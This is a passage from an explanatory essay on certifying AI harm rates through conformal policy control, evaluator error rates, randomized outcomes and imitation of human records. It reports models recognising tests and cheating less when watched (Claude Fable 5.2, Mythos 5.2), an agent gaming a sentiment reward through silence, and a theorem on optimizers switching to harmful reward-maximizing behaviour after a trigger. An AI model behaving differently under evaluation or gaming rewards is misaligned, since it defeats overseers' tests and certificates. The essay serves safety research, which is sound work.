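The estimate in step 4 gives each recorded output a weight w, the ratio of its probability under the clipped policy to its probability under the reference. An output that the clipped policy produces three times as often counts three times as much. The next output is still unknown, so the calculation assumes the worst about it: that it has the largest possible weight, w_max, and a loss of 1. The estimate is

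(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max),

where ℓᵢ is the recorded loss of output i.

Suppose a reference policy writes three kinds of patch: slow ones 80% of the time, fast ones 18% and ones that crash 2%. Training for speed changes these shares to 20%, 40% and 40%. The developer tolerates crashes in up to 10% of outputs. At λ = 3, clipping leaves the slow and fast patches at 0.20 and 0.40 but limits crashing ones to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The total ψ is 0.66, so 0.06/0.66, or 9.1%, of the clipped policy's patches crash. The developer doesn't know these true rates and must rely on the estimates. The table assumes that the recorded outputs match the reference's shares exactly.

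| Clip level λ | True crash rate | Estimate from 1,000 recorded outputs | Estimate from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (same as the reference) | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 12.3% | 21.1% |

With 1,000 outputs, the developer chooses λ = 3. With only 50, the allowance for the next output matters much more, so the developer has to stop at λ = 1.

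The correct ratio cap is λ/ψ, not the clip level λ, because rescaling raises every probability. At λ = 3, crashing patches become 3/0.66, or about 4.5, times as likely as under the reference policy. A developer who put 3 into the ratio-cap bound would certify too low a harm rate.

The order of the search matters too. A developer who tried every λ and kept the largest one that looked safe would tend to choose one whose estimate happened to be too low. Searching upward and stopping at the first failure reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The theorem therefore bounds the expected loss by

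α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen λ changes, in relative terms, when one recorded output replaces another. If α is 10% and ε is 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to calculate when the record contains outputs from several rounds of training. In their experiments, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating the earlier policies as a single mixture, and estimate w_max from samples.

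Rejection sampling does not require judging outputs. The system draws a patch from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, λπ₀/π), and draws again if it rejects the patch. At λ = 3 it accepts every slow or fast patch but only 15% of the crashing ones, since 3 × 0.02/0.40 = 0.15. It accepts about two-thirds of draws overall, so each delivered patch takes 1.5 draws on average. At low clip levels, it takes fewer draws to sample from the reference and accept with probability min(1, π/(λπ₀)).

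Rejection sampling applies the cap to whole outputs without further training, as long as the developer can calculate both models' probabilities. This solves a problem with Carey's quantilizers, where a network trained to stay within a cap might still exceed it.

Rare harms still require many checks. With a tolerance of 1% and a true ratio cap of 100, just covering the allowance for the next output takes about 10,000 recorded outputs, even if none of them shows a loss. That is a third of the number of trusted labels needed for the same rate and cap, because this guarantee holds only on average.

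### Where the losses came from

Prinster and colleagues' main experiments come from three fields, and in none of them did a laboratory or a later event supply the losses.

The medical experiment tested the calibration method without a ratio cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The method then removed low-confidence claims, with the threshold chosen to keep the share of false claims among the rest within a set tolerance, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%. It met every tolerance and kept at least as many true claims as two competing methods. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims true or false by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were written by language models. If one of those model-written answers wrongly lists two drugs as safe together, a claim that repeats the mistake counts as true.

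In the active-learning experiment, a system chose which records to learn from next, preferring those it was uncertain about. The three datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. They had no safety rule, so the team invented one by randomly labeling each record "feasible" or "infeasible", with unusual records more likely to be infeasible. The method kept violations within the 20% tolerance while the system's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were more accurate than without the control, perhaps because the system learned less from infeasible records, which had noisier labels.

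The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols. The team had written that rule into the test function, so the labels were correct by definition. Control at tolerances above 60% slightly improved the results by wasting fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. In a real laboratory, feasibility could be checked by testing whether cells can produce a protein, though this would leave out effects such as toxicity.

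The labels were therefore certain only where the researchers had made up the rule. The mathematics is the same whoever supplies the losses, but the guarantee covers only the losses they record. Suppose that half of the crashing patches crash only on large files, and that the reviewer recording the losses never tries a large file. The reviewer finds 10 crashes among the 1,000 outputs instead of 20. When tested on whole-number clip levels, the procedure now accepts λ = 6, at which the clipped policy crashes 16.7% of the time. The reviewer would record only half of those crashes, so the recorded loss would be 8.3%, which is within the 10% tolerance, and the theorem's conclusion would still hold. The missed crashes both lowered the recorded loss rate and led the procedure to loosen the clip level from 3 to 6.

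### Carrying error rates over to tasks without a check

Some outcomes can be checked but are too expensive to check in every case. A laboratory that can make only 400 of 40,000 proposed molecules can choose the 400 at random and use prediction-powered inference to get a valid estimate for all 40,000. Sampling doesn't help with tasks that no program or experiment can check, such as judging whether a summary is fair or a memo gives wise advice.

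Developers may measure an evaluator on tasks with checkable answers, or on outputs with planted flaws, and assume that its error rates carry over to tasks whose outcomes can't be checked. If f is the evaluator's false positive rate on checkable tasks and f′ is its rate on uncheckable ones, they assume that f′ = f, or at least that f′ exceeds f by no more than some known amount. Testing this directly would require finding out which uncheckable outputs are bad, which would make them checkable. Researchers can, however, test whether error rates carry over from one checkable task to another.

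The most favorable evidence comes from testing a small change, from planted bugs to natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 circuit designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 bugs that language models had written by accident. They wrongly rejected correct designs 21% of the time in the first test and 22% in the second. Accidental bugs may be harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, while a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol.

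How much this matters depends on the calculation. The miss rate tripled, but the catch rate fell only from 98.2% to 94.4%. A developer who estimates the total number of flaws by dividing the confirmed number by the planted catch rate would get a figure about 4% too low, which is a small error for most purposes.

Catch rates can also mislead when evaluators reject work for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. An evaluator that rejects a lot of sound work will catch many planted flaws by accident, so a test should count a catch only if the evaluator identifies the flaw.

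A catch rate measured on one kind of flaw can be much too high for another. *EngTrace* (2025) planted defects in 120 solutions to engineering problems. Half of the defects changed one digit in a displayed number, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. The benchmark's automatic checks found none of the misstated rules, and four model judges labeled at most about a third of them as errors. In the *ProReviewer* test of planted errors in research papers, the rival system AI-Scientist-v2 mentioned 26% of the errors in results but only 9% of those in findings. A developer who planted errors only in results would have overestimated the system's catch rate for findings almost threefold.

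Planting flaws doesn't reveal how many others are present. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) tested model judges on 100 programs in the old business language COBOL, each with several deliberate errors. The programs could also contain unplanned errors, so the true total was unknown. In its place, the study used the number of errors found by either the judge or a separate analysis tool, which leaves out any that both missed.

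Fiedler's test on exam questions showed that error rates can change even when the subject and the evaluator stay the same. On mathematics questions, reusing one model's error rates for another made their estimated accuracies differ by 8.9 points, although their true accuracies were almost equal. Corrections to a judge's stated confidence might also fail to carry over. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

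*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is the study closest to the step developers want to take. It had five models and three people score the same items on several criteria. On task quality, the most checkable criterion, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%. Agreement with people isn't the same as accuracy, and when models and people disagree on subjective questions, the people may be wrong. But a developer who had measured these models only on task quality would have greatly overestimated their agreement with people on the subjective criteria.

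Training may widen the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a concern that models trained with verifiable rewards could improve faster at research on AI capabilities than at alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If the same happens to evaluators, their scores on checkable tasks will rise while their errors elsewhere stay the same, and the old relation between f and f′ will no longer hold.

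These results count against assuming that f′ = f. A developer could instead measure f on many kinds of checkable task and plan for the worst rate found. This is more cautious, but f′ could still be worse, because uncheckable tasks are not a random selection of all tasks. A flaw that is hard for a program to check, for example because it involves an unstated purpose or a missing fact, may also be hard for an evaluator to notice. Checkable tasks are more useful for ruling evaluators out, since an evaluator that misses misstated formulas in engineering problems is unlikely to do better on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

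### Outcomes that come too late

Many tasks that nobody can check today will eventually have visible results, but the results may take too long to appear. Suppose the buggy patch reads files through a buffer of 4,096 bytes and handles ten files a day, of effectively random length. One file in 4,096 will trigger the bug, so on average it takes more than a year to lose the first record. A developer who approved every patch that lost no records in its first month would approve 93% of the patches with this bug. A lost record is a perfectly reliable sign of the bug, but a one-month check has a higher false positive rate than most of the model judges described earlier.

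People may also fail to trace the outcome to the output. A missing record might become a wrong invoice that a customer pays without noticing. A patient who gets worse after following a model's advice might have gotten worse anyway. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study cases like the patient's, for medical treatments and other interventions. They count a person as harmed if the outcome is worse with the treatment than it would have been without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so even a complete record doesn't show who was harmed.

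Suppose that in a randomized trial 90% of patients do well with a model's advice and 85% do well without it. The advice may have helped 5% of patients and harmed none, or helped 15% and harmed 10%. The trial's totals would be the same in both cases. Jin and Egami replace the unobservable harm with a proxy that is in the data. This lets them guarantee, for randomized experiments, that the probability of treating someone whom the treatment would harm is at most α. They assume nothing about how outcomes depend on people's characteristics, but new cases must come from the same population as the recorded ones.

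Randomization also lets a company evaluate a reference without judging any of its outputs. The company could answer a random half of requests with the reference, handle the rest as before, and compare outcomes between the two groups. This gives a relative certificate, with the company's earlier practice as the baseline. It can reveal harms that someone reading the outputs would miss, even if they checked each one for correctness. For example, Jin and Egami cite a study in which generative AI without guardrails harmed high-school students' learning in mathematics.

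Few developers have such data. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that AI assurance almost everywhere examines a model's outputs instead of their outcomes, and that there is little monitoring after release.

Some outcomes are too severe to wait for. Ruling out a death rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outcomes without a death, and if the true rate were exactly that high, an average of three patients would die during the wait. A hospital could instead count the dangerous prescriptions that its pharmacists stop before a patient takes them. That count is available sooner and doesn't require any deaths, but it makes the pharmacists evaluators again and omits every drug interaction they don't know about.

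### Matching the test to real use

Even if every output is checked correctly, the measured harm rate can be wrong when the test prompts differ from the ones users send. The weights in conformal policy control correct for the change from one policy to another only if the prompts stay the same, and Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating if the prompts begin to shift. For example, a reference policy's harmful outputs might all be answers to questions about drug doses. If those questions make up 1% of test prompts but 5% of real ones, the real harm rate is five times the measured rate. A developer can correct for this by reweighting the test prompts, but only if they know how common the questions are in both sets.

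A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, the instructions and tools built around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another's unchanged. An audit therefore has to test the reference policy inside the product people will use, and name the version tested.

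Even identical requests may not be enough if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. The same article reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

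A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a certificate only if it changes what the model does. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behavior changed or by how much.

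*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if an audit contained a similar cue, a developer would certify a rate of 7% for a model that cheats in 34% of real cases, and any distance bound would multiply the error.

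All of these are finished models that have gone through extensive reinforcement learning. A reference that has gone through only supervised fine-tuning may react much less to signs of a test, but we can't assume this of a reference taken from a later checkpoint. Making tests more realistic should help in either case. UK AISI built a tool for this purpose that simulates real working environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also examined whether the four models they tested could tell evaluation from deployment.

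When a program or an experiment can check outputs, a developer can avoid simulation by checking a random sample from the record of real use. The model can't have behaved differently on the sampled outputs, because the developer chose them only after the model had produced them. However, users will already have received any harmful ones. To prevent this, the developer can run the reference policy on copies of real requests and withhold its answers, but then nobody can observe how those answers would have affected users.

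## Relying on the record of the humans the reference imitates

Trusted labels, panels of judges, critics and automatic checks all depend on examining the reference's outputs. The argument from human origin requires no such examination, so it contradicts step 3 of the circularity argument. If it is correct, a good imitation of people will rarely do what people almost never do, and a developer can know this before reading any outputs.

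The record of human conduct is also far larger than any sample a developer could pay for. Certifying a harm rate of 1% at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats took about 18 million trusted labels. If programmers have shipped 30 million patches and none wiped out a company's records, then by the same arithmetic the human rate is below one in ten million, with 95% confidence. Nobody had to review the patches, because a company that lost all its records would have noticed.

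### From quantilizers to human extinction

Taylor's quantilizer relies on an early version of this argument when its reference distribution comes from people. In an example from MIRI, an AI told to reduce cancer might do so by spreading another fatal illness. People would find that plan bizarre and almost never choose it, so it has a tiny weight in the reference distribution, and the ratio cap keeps its weight small in the quantilizer too. The same applies to seizing control of resources or handing the task to a second AI that optimizes without limit. MIRI adds that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution.

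*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be failing at the imitation it was trained to do.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only pure imitators. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term dangerous, because training makes them as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The optimized policy therefore benefits from the human record only through a bound on its distance from the reference. Some developers no longer impose this bound. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that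 recent work, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, sometimes omits the KL penalty.

### Carey's human players

Carey tested the idea with real human records. He set a limit, k, on how far the proxy reward may overrate the demonstrations. The limit reflects the view that a teacher may leave some wishes out of the reward if their actions show them. For example, a pinball player who never traps the ball between the bumpers shows the AI not to do so, even if trapping it would earn points.

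| Game | Proxy reward | What ordinary reinforcement learning did | Human record | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 runs, played by the experimenter | Somewhat worse |
| Hopping robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 runs, played by Carey and a student in about four hours | Much better at q = 0.01, little different otherwise |
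| Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 games from a public collection | Somewhat worse |

The hopping robot shows why a human record can help. Human runs with more forward lean also tended to go better, so selecting for lean favored good runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which wasn't limited to imitating those runs, also earned a high proxy reward, but its true performance was poor.

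The sizes of the records may partly explain the mixed results. The top 1% is about 38 hopping runs but only about four pinball games, which is very little to learn from.

In pinball, the value of k depends on how much time the human players spent trapping the ball. A record with no trapping would give k = 0, no matter how much the designer disliked the trick. But Carey could not have measured the harm rate from the record of play without the program he had written to detect a trapped ball.

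### What the record covers

People sometimes cause harm. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who occasionally speeds or drifts out of the lane, so the driver's demonstrations break rules that the designers want a robot to follow. Such a record can still support a certificate if someone has counted the violations. A known human rate of one in 1,000 is as usable as a rate of zero, though it permits less optimization.

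A bigger difficulty is that a language model learns mainly from what people have written, which is a poor guide to how often they do the things they write about. Very few people commit murder, but many have written about it. If a developer connects the model to tools that carry out what it writes, the relevant rate is how often people write about such acts in similar contexts, and the record of their conduct doesn't contain that rate.

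Cohen and Hutter consider an extreme version of this worry, in which a model treats its situation as a story about an AI that takes over the world, and writes the next chapter. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of their stories contains no plan that would work. This is a good reply for world domination, but it doesn't extend to harms people know how to cause. A story about a disgruntled employee could easily include a working command that deletes a company's files.

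The record also reflects the limits on what people could do. Nobody has ever held total power over humanity, so we have no observations of how people behave when they have it, and some would surely abuse it. An imitator with only human abilities inherits those limits along with people's habits. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes having a model predict people in general instead of copying the ones it has seen. Such a model could produce what no person so far could have written, because it might predict people who would exist only under some future condition. The paper counts this as an advantage, since the model could become more capable while remaining human-like, but there is no record of how those people would behave.

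Developers usually want the optimized policy to exceed human ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that staying close to human conduct works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another commenter thought that rewards can extrapolate further than behavior. For example, one could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have tried some of the steps toward it.

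Another gap appears at scale, because the human record supports a limit on a model's average rate of harm but not on how many of its failures happen at once. Suppose that each doctor gives dangerous advice about a given drug in one consultation out of 1,000. On a day with 10,000 consultations about that drug, about ten patients receive the bad advice. A model with a flaw in its knowledge of the drug may give the same bad advice to all 10,000. If the model has such a flaw for one drug in 1,000, its average rate of harm is the same as the doctors', but its failures happen together.

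Speed matters because other people help keep human harm rates low. When an employee starts deleting the wrong files, a colleague may stop them after the tenth, but an agent could delete 10,000 in the same time. The losses in the human record are small partly because colleagues step in, and an imitation of the employee doesn't include those colleagues.

### Checked, or only accepted

The argument also assumes that any harm would appear in the human record. This is reasonable for the destruction of a company's records, but not for the code reviewer's buggy patch, which loses only an occasional record. Programmers may have written thousands of patches with that bug, and reviewers may have accepted them without anyone tracing the few lost records to the cause. A developer who counts incident reports would then find a human harm rate near zero, but a reference that imitates those programmers perfectly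 would write the bug as often as they did.

A long record doesn't help if no one compared it with outcomes. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and a model trained on their notes would have imitated a practice that the profession accepted. Peer-reviewed papers and approved code have the same weakness, because people with the blind spots described earlier decided what to accept. When the record consists of such approvals, the argument from origin repeats step 4 of the circularity argument, with past evaluators in place of present ones.

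A developer can correct some of this by studying the effects of a random sample of old human work, which may already have years of visible consequences that fresh outputs lack. But the developer then has to check those outcomes and trace them to their causes, which is the kind of examination the argument was supposed to avoid.

### Does the imitator match the people?

Even a perfect record describes people, and the reference is only a model of them. Let τ stand for the trusted people's policy, alongside the reference π₀ and the optimized policy π. Three divergences then matter:

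- Imitation training makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small.
- The penalty in reinforcement learning keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small.
- Safety requires KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, because the harm rate that the record supplies belongs to τ.

With ordinary distances, two points that both lie near a third must lie near each other, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality. KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with two outcomes. Call them "safe" and "catastrophe", and suppose that people never cause the catastrophe, while the reference causes it with probability 0.005. The optimized policy is identical to the reference. Then

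KL(τ ‖ π₀) = 1 · ln(1 / 0.995) ≈ 0.005,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0,

KL(π ‖ τ) = 0.005 · ln(0.005 / 0) + 0.995 · ln(0.995 / 1) = ∞.

The first two divergences can be arbitrarily small, but the third is still infinite if the reference gives the catastrophe any nonzero probability.

The trouble comes from the direction of the first divergence, which averages over what people do. It heavily penalizes a reference that misses something people often do, but hardly penalizes one that adds something they never do. Suppose people cause a certain harm once in a billion outputs, and the reference causes it once in 1,000. This raises the training loss by only about 0.001 nats per output, while the loss on a whole answer is often hundreds of nats. Under a ratio cap of 100, a developer who trusted the human record would certify a harm rate of one in ten million, when the true rate could be one in ten.

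If KL(τ ‖ π₀) is at most δ, the reference can give up to 1 − e^(−δ) of its probability to outputs that people never produce. To limit that share to one in 10,000 through the quality of imitation alone, a developer would need δ below 0.0001 nats for a complete output. Nobody can confirm such a small divergence from the training loss, because the loss is the divergence plus the natural unpredictability of human text, which is unknown.

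We can't calculate the divergence in the safer direction either. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that KL(π ‖ τ) requires the expert's actual probabilities, while demonstrations alone are enough to evaluate the reverse divergence. We have people's outputs, but we don't know what probability they would have given to an output none of them produced.

A network might also imitate people only during training. In one scenario, a goal-directed part of it supplies good imitations until deployment and then pursues something else. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would do nothing useful in training except approve the imitation, so further training should gradually remove it. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

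### Little constraint in new situations

The counterexample shows that the divergences permit a gap between people and imitator. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that even an ideal learner would leave a gap that an optimizer can exploit. The learner is a Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs that predict well gain weight as data arrives. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

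The proof constructs a rival to each program that predicts people well:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the date reaching 2030.
2. Copy the program, and add an instruction to switch, once the event happens, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. Count the extra bits, Δ, needed to describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it. The rival's initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
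4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability to the switch.

An optimizer can make that switch with certainty while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 30, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the optimizer could make it with a divergence of 21 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 30 nats over a 300-token answer. The switch also adds to the divergence only once, however long the optimizer then acts, and the optimizer can save its allowance by imitating people until the event occurs.

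More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, so the optimizer has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

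The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximum reward requires harmful behavior, which Cohen and colleagues assume for very capable agents with imperfect rewards. They don't calculate Δ for any real system. Thirty bits makes the arithmetic easy, but describing a learned reward model could take far more.

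The result also depends on how a developer measures distance. Under a ratio cap of 100 on everything the agent does, a switch with a probability of one in a billion could rise only to one in ten million. The real probability could be higher, because the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's share. But an optimizer can't turn a tiny probability into a certainty, as it can under a KL budget. Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than KL, because Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer constrained by it increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference imitates people perfectly.

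Cohen and Hutter, who wrote this paper with others, also wrote the one that calls imitation probably safe. The two papers are compatible. In the imitation paper, they consider the objection that an imitator might learn the wrong rule, because "do this optimally" is simpler than "do this as a person would". They answer that a model of the whole dataset would be oddly cumbersome if it had people acting like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few. A cumbersome rule has a low weight, so an imitator on its own will rarely follow it. Theorem 1 covers the case where an optimizer searches for that rule.

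### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The pretrained open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the score became the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

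The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over the conversation could not exceed a set budget, which they raised gradually during training. Three runs ended with a budget of 20 nats. Four ended with 10 nats, and the team discarded one of these because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

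The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student tended to reply with an empty turn too, and the classifier scored that as neutral (0.5). Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't keep the conversation completely silent, but it still used nearly all its budget on silence. The first few replies used most of the budget, because once the transcript had become a pattern of mutual silence, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, and continuing used almost none.

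GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained reference over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89%. When the team doubled the conversation length and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

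A policy that always does something people do in only one of 22,000 conversations is 10 nats from human behavior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behavior, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates people.

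This supports the claim that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behavior that people wouldn't show, and that an optimizer can amplify it with little divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, as the team acknowledges. The team also didn't measure how often people behave this way. Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, and badly formatted transcripts with blank turns may be more common there than silent teachers are in classrooms, so some of the silence could be accurate imitation of those transcripts rather than of teachers. The resulting behavior was also rude rather than disastrous. Even so, the important result for a certificate is that 10 nats was enough to take a language model far from anything its human record would lead us to expect.

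### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper's imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human. It ranks models by weight, which measures how well the evidence supports them, and includes each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

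Suppose two equally plausible models predict how an engineer would respond to a full disk.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Move logs to another disk | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 20% |

If the engineer would never delete the logs, model A is right. The ordinary average still gives deletion a 2.5% probability, which an optimizer can exploit, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero.

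If the true human policy is in the set, the imitator's probability for every action is at most the human's. Replacing the imitator with the human in the KL formula therefore can't raise the result, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is within b nats of the human. This inequality, which ordinary imitation couldn't provide, lets a developer use the human harm rate in a KL bound. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

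This approach requires people to remain available. In the example, a policy that never asks is at least −ln(0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the imitator, so an agent with a budget of 0.1 nats would sometimes have to stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite. Requests therefore become rarer, but they may never end. For example, if the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

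They also ran a small simulation in which the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

The proven limits are much weaker than this performance. With the simulation's settings, the limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, though the sum couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events which are unlikely under the human remain unlikely under the imitator. With the same settings, the limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 100% only if its probability under the human is smaller than 10 to the power of −10¹⁹. These theorems describe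 long-run behavior, but their numerical limits are too weak for a developer to use in a certificate.

Two assumptions are also hard to meet. The set of models has to include the exact truth about the human, and choosing α requires estimating how much weight the truth had at the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that the first is unrealistic in many settings. A practical version might compare several trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Networks trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake, as judges do. Cohen and colleagues still called the remedy a theoretical alternative in the final version of their paper, published in July 2025.

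Later work tries to avoid the enormous set of models. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has asked about before, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the agent's whole life. This is demanding because the chances of staying safe at each step multiply. A 99.99% chance per step leaves only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps. The approach also needs a measure of similarity that separates dangerous situations from familiar ones. For example, a file of 4,096 bytes looks almost the same as one of 4,095, but only the first triggers the bug in the patch.

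Asking a human doesn't improve on that human's judgment either. A reviewer who would approve that patch will approve it when the agent asks. The agent is guaranteed to behave like the people it consults, but this doesn't establish the true value of their behavior.

### Which harms a human record can certify

A human record is most useful for harms that people notice quickly and can trace to a cause.

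| Harm | Would the record reveal it? | What else the developer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that deletes a company's database | Yes, usually within hours | How much more often the reference does it than people |
| A patch that loses one record a year | Rarely | The human rate, and the same comparison |
| Medical advice that omits a dangerous interaction | Only if someone connects the injury to the advice | The human rate, and the same comparison |
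| The same bad advice to a million people in one day | No, because no single adviser has had that reach | How often the model's failures coincide |
| Taking control of humanity | Yes, it has never happened | Whether people would refrain if they could do it |

For the first kind of harm, the comparison can be loose. Suppose the human rate is one in ten million, the ratio cap is 100, and the developer wants to certify a harm rate of at most 1%. The reference's rate then has to be below one in 10,000, so the reference may do the harm up to 1,000 times as often as people. But confirming that factor by sampling takes about 30,000 of the reference's outputs, the same number a developer with no human record would need.

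Checking those outputs may take little effort, since a program can run each patch on a copy of a database and test whether the data survives. The harms that are clearest in the record therefore tend to be ones a developer could measure directly. The main exceptions are harms that appear only after real use and are too serious to provoke, such as deaths from bad prescriptions. Hospitals may already have records of how often doctors' prescriptions cause such deaths. A developer could use that rate as an upper limit for the reference if the reference is a working pessimistic imitator, but if it is an ordinary language model, the developer would have to guess how many times higher its rate might be.
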